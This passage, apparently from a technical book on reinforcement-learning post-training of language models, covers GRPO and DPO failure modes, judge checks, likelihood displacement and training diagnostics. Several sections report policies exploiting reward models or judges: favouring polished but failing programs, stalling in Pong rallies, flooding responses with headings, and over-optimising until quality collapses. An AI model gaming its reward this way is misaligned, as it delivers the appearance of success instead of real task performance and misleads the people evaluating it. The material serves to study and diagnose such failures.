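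Suppose that 10% of a policy's programs are polished and that the judge gives these a score of 1 and all others 0. One program in a thousand passes the tests, and every passing program happens to be polished. With β = 0.1, the best policy under this reward almost always writes polished programs, and 1% of its programs pass, ten times the original rate. The chance that a group of eight contains a success rises from 0.8% to 7.7%. Training can continue from there if the trainer switches to the verifier, but 99% of the programs will go on failing if the judge's score remains the only reward.

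Suppose instead that every passing program is unpolished. The best policy under the same reward then passes about once in 2.2 million attempts. In both cases the judge's average score rises from 0.1 to almost 1, so we cannot tell from the score which case applies.

Real experiments show milder versions of this. When Christiano and colleagues collected human-style comparisons only at the start of training in Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies. Yao and colleagues tested their shortest-path models on the related problem of finding the maximum flow through a network. The average closeness of wrong answers rose from 0.11 to about 0.30, but accuracy rose only from 6.9% to about 8%. Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote six bold headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses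 with two. The pairs taught it to add headings but not how many to use, and it ended up writing 81, with nearly every word a heading.

GRPO has a further problem with partial credit, which Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *CoRPO*. They trained a model to judge which of two answers was correct, with positive rewards for right verdicts and −1 or −2 for wrong ones. In one group, a wrong verdict with a reward of −1 got a positive advantage because the average reward was −1.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give that average. After standardisation, each verdict with a reward of −1 would get an advantage of +0.38 and the one with −2 would get −2.65, so training would make the milder failures more likely. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of responses were failures with a positive advantage.

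Their remedy keeps the baseline from falling below the threshold for a correct response, here 0. The seven then get −1 and the eighth −2, before any standardisation. This slowed learning on hard problems. Halfway through training on code, the model gave at least one right verdict in sixteen tries on 75.6% of hard coding problems, against 87.0% for GRPO. By the end the two were nearly level, at 80.9% and 81.7%, and the model trained with the new method was 1.5 points more accurate on mathematics, which it had not trained on. The remedy also removes any push towards the nearest miss when every attempt fails, which is when training may need it.

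### Checking the judge before training

Bansal and colleagues checked their rubric against expert labels that they had held back. That shows whether the judge agrees with experts, but a trainer also needs to know whether the failures it prefers lead to success. The following check measures this:

1. Choose tasks like the hard ones that the policy solves a few per cent of the time. At p = 0.001, measuring any change would take too many attempts.
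2. Sample failed attempts and form about 200 pairs, each from a single task. Ask the judge about each pair in both orders, and drop the pairs on which it contradicts itself.
3. Give each failed attempt back to the current policy to repair, 32 times, and count how many repairs pass the verifier. A stronger model should not do the repairs, as the star-graph experiment with capable provers suggests.
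4. Count how often the judge preferred the attempt with more successful repairs, leaving out ties. With 200 usable pairs, a judge that guesses will usually land between 43% and 57%.
5. Repeat the count on pairs of similar length and style. If the judge's advantage disappears, it was probably responding to polish.
6. Train one copy of the policy briefly on the judge's pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then measure both success rates with the verifier.

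The repairs take about 12,800 attempts, far fewer than the million or so needed to get a thousand informative groups on the repair task at p = 0.001. The last step matters because, in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a judge's rankings did not predict the gain in correct answers. Reversed labels are a good control because both copies train on the same text, so any difference between them comes from the judge's preferences.

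A judge that passes the check can supply the reward for groups in which every attempt fails, while the verifier supplies it for the other groups. The trainer should repeat the check as the policy changes, since the Pong agents went wrong when their reward model was trained only on early play.

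## Recognising failures during training

DPO loss can fall, or training reward can rise, without the policy solving more tasks. Most of the failures below are visible only when the trainer also plots a quantity such as the probability of known correct responses or the success rate on unseen tasks.

### The chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain passing program 10% of the time, a certain failing one 30% of the time and other failing programs 60% of the time. After some DPO training on the pair, the shares are 5%, 3% and 92%. With β = 0.1, the margin is

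m = 0.1 · [ ln(0.05/0.10) − ln(0.03/0.30) ] = 0.1 · (−0.69 + 2.30) = 0.16

The loss has improved from 0.693 to 0.616, but the success rate has halved.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives when a single DPO step causes it. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

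- **passing program:** ‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋
- **failing program:** g₊ · g₋ − ‖g₋‖²

where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Take a model with two parameters, g₊ = (1, 0) and g₋ = (2, 1). The passing program changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the failing one by 2 − 5 = −3, so both fall while the gap between them grows. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the failing program has the larger one. Two attempts at the same function often share most of their code, which makes similar gradients likely.

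Razin and colleagues produced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. The two words have similar meanings, so subtracting one word's direction from the other's removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can favour unrelated or opposite words.

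They found the same problem in safety training. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training the model on the labelled pairs with DPO lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of failed programs, described in the previous section as a possible source of signal, carry a similar risk when the two programs are nearly the same.

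A trainer can tell whether chosen responses are becoming less likely by plotting the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, because the margin between them can grow even while both fall. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, which the trainer can check by sampling new responses and running the verifier on them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that mathematics and reasoning are more at risk because only a few responses are correct. If only one in a thousand sampled programs passes (p = 0.001), almost all the probability that a passing program loses goes to failing ones.

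Razin and colleagues also developed a way to find the responsible pairs before training. For each response, they add up the model's hidden states (the internal vectors from which it predicts each token) into one vector H, then calculate

similarity score = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients, but needs only one pass through the data. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in low-scoring subsets. The edit distance between two responses did not predict the fall. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs lowered the refusal rate again.

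Throwing away 85% of the pairs is a high price when few contain a success, so a change to the loss may be more practical. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), published in November, reports that a likelihood term largely suppressed the decline in its DPO runs, though it did not test the same runs without the term. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) describes DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

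penalty = β · λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y₊ | x) / π(y₊ | x) ) )

In the example above, a λ of 5 gives a penalty of 0.35. The loss then rises from 0.693 to 0.79, so training no longer favours that change.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) found that chosen responses that become less likely early in training rarely recover. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained for four passes over a set of summaries, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass fell again in every later pass. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), so the restraint on a response tightens as its probability falls. This cut the figure to 4.21%.

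SquaredPO is poorly suited to rare successes. Its implicit reward is β · (log z)/z, where z is a program's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. This reward peaks when z is e, about 2.7, and beyond that point the loss pushes a passing program's probability back down. The loss would therefore not raise a program from 0.1% to more than about 0.27%.

A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses is often less serious than it looks in the training logs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in each token's log-probability after DPO in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the worst token in a typical response dropped by about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token is unchanged.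 Im and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while the chosen responses become less likely. They add a penalty that keeps the combined, length-adjusted probability of the chosen and rejected responses constant, which raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms.

### The same fall under GRPO

GRPO makes failed responses less likely, which can also lower the likelihood of correct ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct responses often became only slightly more likely after training, or less likely.

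Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked this until training collapsed in models that answer questions with a search engine. At first the reward rose while the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, the log-probability declined steadily while the reward kept rising. The log-probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed. Someone monitoring only the reward would have had no warning for over a hundred steps.

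To confirm the cause, Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and applied one GRPO update per question, restoring the weights each time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. Many wrong responses began with a good search and went wrong later. By step 140, about 60% of them opened with a search that found the same documents as a correct response's search, and GRPO was penalising those searches.

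One remedy for collapse in GRPO adds a penalty only when an action has become less likely, and only on the tokens responsible. It raised average accuracy by a relative 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Part of that gain reflects how badly plain GRPO performed, since it regularly collapsed in this setting.

### Failures far outnumber successes

At a success rate of p = 0.05, a response in a group of eight gets a negative advantage 29% of the time and a positive one 5% of the time. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HPO* that the many negative updates then overwhelm the few positive ones. They multiply negative advantages by a factor α between 0 and 1, which they call hysteretic weighting. They also stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation, and they divide each response's loss by the average response length instead of its own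 length.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) complicates this argument by noting that the advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, so the imbalance is in the number of updates, not in their total weight.

Hysteretic weighting may help for a different reason. With σ again the group's standard deviation and ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ the average gradients of successes and failures, the update on a fresh batch is

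σ² · (ḡ₊ − α · ḡ₋) = α · σ² · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋) + (1 − α) · σ² · ḡ₊

The first term is Dr. GRPO's usual contrast, and the second imitates the successful responses. Combining them protects correct responses from the fall in probability described above. In the two-parameter example, an α of 0.4 changes the passing program's log-probability by 1 − 0.4 · 2 = +0.2 instead of −1.

Sana and colleagues tested several values of α on TeleLogs, a set of fault-finding problems from 5G networks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

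| Training | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (successes only) | 0.71 | 16 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| α = 1 (full weight on failures) | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive α | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Without any negative updates, the model stopped reasoning and guessed in 16 tokens. The adaptive version sets α to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, and keeps it between 0.4 and 1. α therefore stays at 0.4 when most groups contain only one success, and rises as successes become common.

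On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.54 after 200 steps with adaptive weighting and 0.40 with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, both methods scored 0.58. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adaptive weighting kept its lead, scoring 0.65 against 0.58. The method therefore mostly speeds up early learning. It cannot help with silent groups, where every advantage is already zero.

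### Common solutions crowd out rare ones

A training run can raise the average success rate while making some tasks nearly unsolvable. This shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For two tasks with success rates of 50% and 1%, the average pass@1 is 25.5% and the average pass@256 is 96%. If training moves the success rates to 90% and 0.01%, the average pass@1 rises to 45% and the average pass@256 falls to 51%.

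*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this loss to the group size. Suppose half of a policy's attempts at a task are correct, including the 2% of attempts that use a certain unusual method. If that method doesn't appear in a group, an update can reinforce the common method and reduce the probability of the rare one. The chance of such an update is 48% in groups of two, 84% in groups of eight, 52% in groups of 32 and 8% in groups of 128. Very small groups do little harm because their attempts often all receive the same reward, which produces no update, while very large groups usually contain the rare method.

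F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is the number of successes. With γ = 0.5 and groups of eight, a group with one success keeps 94% of its weight, an evenly split group 71% and a group with seven successes 35%. Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
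|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, groups of eight, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, groups of eight, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO, groups of eight | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO recovered what GRPO had lost and matched the pass@256 of groups four times as large. But lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller average update produced most of the same recovery. The evidence for the weighting itself is stronger on tests unlike the training data, where pass@256 was 55.9% with GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 63.3% with F-GRPO. F-GRPO raised pass@256 on mathematics by an average of 3.9 points across three models and three versions of group-based training.

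Measuring pass@256 takes at least 256 attempts per task. To use less compute, a trainer can instead store correct responses that were unlikely under the starting model and track their log-probabilities. Plyusov and colleagues used both measures. The stored responses lost the most probability with groups of eight, which also had the lowest pass@256.

Yu and colleagues did nearly the opposite of hysteretic weighting by cutting the weight of successes to a tenth. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this gave higher pass@k than GRPO on all three test sets but risked instability late in training. Multiplying the weight of successes by ten made the model's outputs much less varied and lowered pass@k at larger k. Both papers may be right for their own conditions, because extra weight on successes is more useful when successes are rare and more harmful when a few familiar solutions dominate.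 Nobody has compared the two weightings on the same tasks.

### The reward keeps rising while quality drops

When a policy exploits a reward model's errors, true quality can rise for a while before it collapses. Suppose the reference writes ordinary responses 90% of the time, good ones 9.99% of the time and a strange kind 0.01% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.5, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the strange ones 1.5. The best policies under different KL penalties are then:

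| β | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.04 |

The learned reward is a good guide to true quality for most rows of the table. The two start to diverge at β = 0.1, although true quality is still rising there, and at β = 0.05 nearly every response is strange.

DPO can over-optimise even though it uses no separate reward model. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation runs, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons with its starting model after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO stayed at about 51% throughout, so it avoided this decline but barely improved on the starting model.

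Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes how over-optimisation tends to appear during training. The reward stays flat or rises while the KL divergence climbs, the text becomes repetitive and an independent judge's scores fall, usually between steps 50 and 150. Verma recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005 and a repetition penalty. In a milder form that appears later, responses keep getting longer but no more accurate, and Verma recommends averaging the loss over tokens differently. These are rules of thumb from runs on one or a few GPUs, mostly with verifiers or hand-built rewards.

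Regular evaluation on a fixed set of unseen prompts can show when a rising training reward no longer reflects better responses. The responses should be scored by a verifier or human judges that play no part in training, and the checkpoint with the best score should be kept. The reward can also rise while the evaluation score falls because training and evaluation format their prompts differently. In that case, formatting errors are common in evaluation and absent in training.

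### A run that stayed at zero for 156 steps

Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning earned a reward of 0.000 at every one of its 156 steps. A dashboard for such a run reads as follows:

| Panel | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.000 | no attempt has passed |
| Spread of rewards within groups | 0 | no contrast to learn from |
| Share of silent groups | 100% | no update from the reward |
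| Groups with every attempt wrong | 100% | the task is too hard or the set-up is broken |
| Groups with every attempt right | 0% | the task is not too easy |

The loss adds little, because a KL term can move it even when the policy learns nothing about the task.

The trainer has to read some responses to tell an impossible task from a broken set-up. Verma first checks whether the responses finish. In an early Countdown run, a 256-token limit cut off every response. With a 1,024-token limit, only about 3% were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Verma then checks whether the program that extracts the answer finds it. One model in the book used all 512 of its permitted tokens on reasoning before reaching an answer, so the program extracted a number from the middle of the reasoning.

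The 156-step run had neither fault. The task was far beyond the base model, and the remedy was to start with easier tasks and work up. A pilot would have shown this before launch, and a stopping rule would have limited the waste. If each step samples 256 responses, 12 steps without a success put the average p below about 0.1%, and 156 steps put it below 0.008%. A trainer can decide in advance how low this bound must fall before a run is considered hopeless.

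A rule for stopping a training run should count successes over the whole run instead of reacting to individual steps with zero reward. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems because about 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss. But the model was learning steadily, and the mean reward on the remaining steps was 0.48.

Adding points for correct formatting can hide this kind of failure, because the total reward rises as the model learns to put its answer in a box, even if accuracy stays at zero. Verma multiplies the formatting score by the correctness score instead of adding them, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however well it is formatted.

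Verma also monitors entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 usually means that the policy is settling on one response, and Verma intervenes when entropy stays below 0.10 for ten steps. Warnings like this tend to come 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks down. The right threshold depends on the model and the task.

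### Symptoms, causes and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| DPO margin grows, chosen responses become less likely | pairs of very similar responses | run the verifier on fresh responses |
| GRPO reward rises, correct responses become less likely | failures that share good steps with successes | apply one update and measure the correct responses again |
| Answers shrink to a few tokens | too little weight on failures, or, as in one online DPO run, short answers that were right more often at the start | compare accuracy by length |
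| pass@1 rises, pass@256 falls | common solutions crowd out rare ones | track stored correct responses that were unlikely at the start |
| Reward rises, success on unseen tasks falls | over-optimisation or mismatched prompts | compare formatting errors, then read the highest-scoring responses |
| Reward is zero at every step | cut-off responses, faulty answer extraction or p near zero | read responses and verify a known correct answer |
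| Reward is zero at most steps | hard tasks, some of them learnable | plot success on the other steps |
| Reward levels off, more groups are silent | too few tasks of middling difficulty | count all-right and all-wrong groups separately |
| Entropy slides towards zero | collapse onto one response | compare the responses within a group |

### What a fair comparison has to report

Several comparisons in the earlier sections would have been easier to interpret with five figures for each method:

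- **Initial p**, measured on the training tasks with the training prompt, and as a distribution, since an average can hide a mixture of solved and impossible tasks.
- **Samples drawn**, including discarded groups, pilots and the responses behind stored pairs.
- **Compute**, counting teachers, judges and reward models. As with step-level rewards, a method can lead at an equal number of updates and trail at an equal number of tokens.
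- **Seeds**, meaning the number of independent runs and the spread of their results. When p is very small, chance decides when the first success arrives, so single runs are especially unreliable.
- **Held-out success**, judged by something other than the training reward, at both pass@1 and a large k, with the number of test tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 tasks and 2.2 points with 500. Verma saw a ranking based on 36 tasks change when the test grew to 500.
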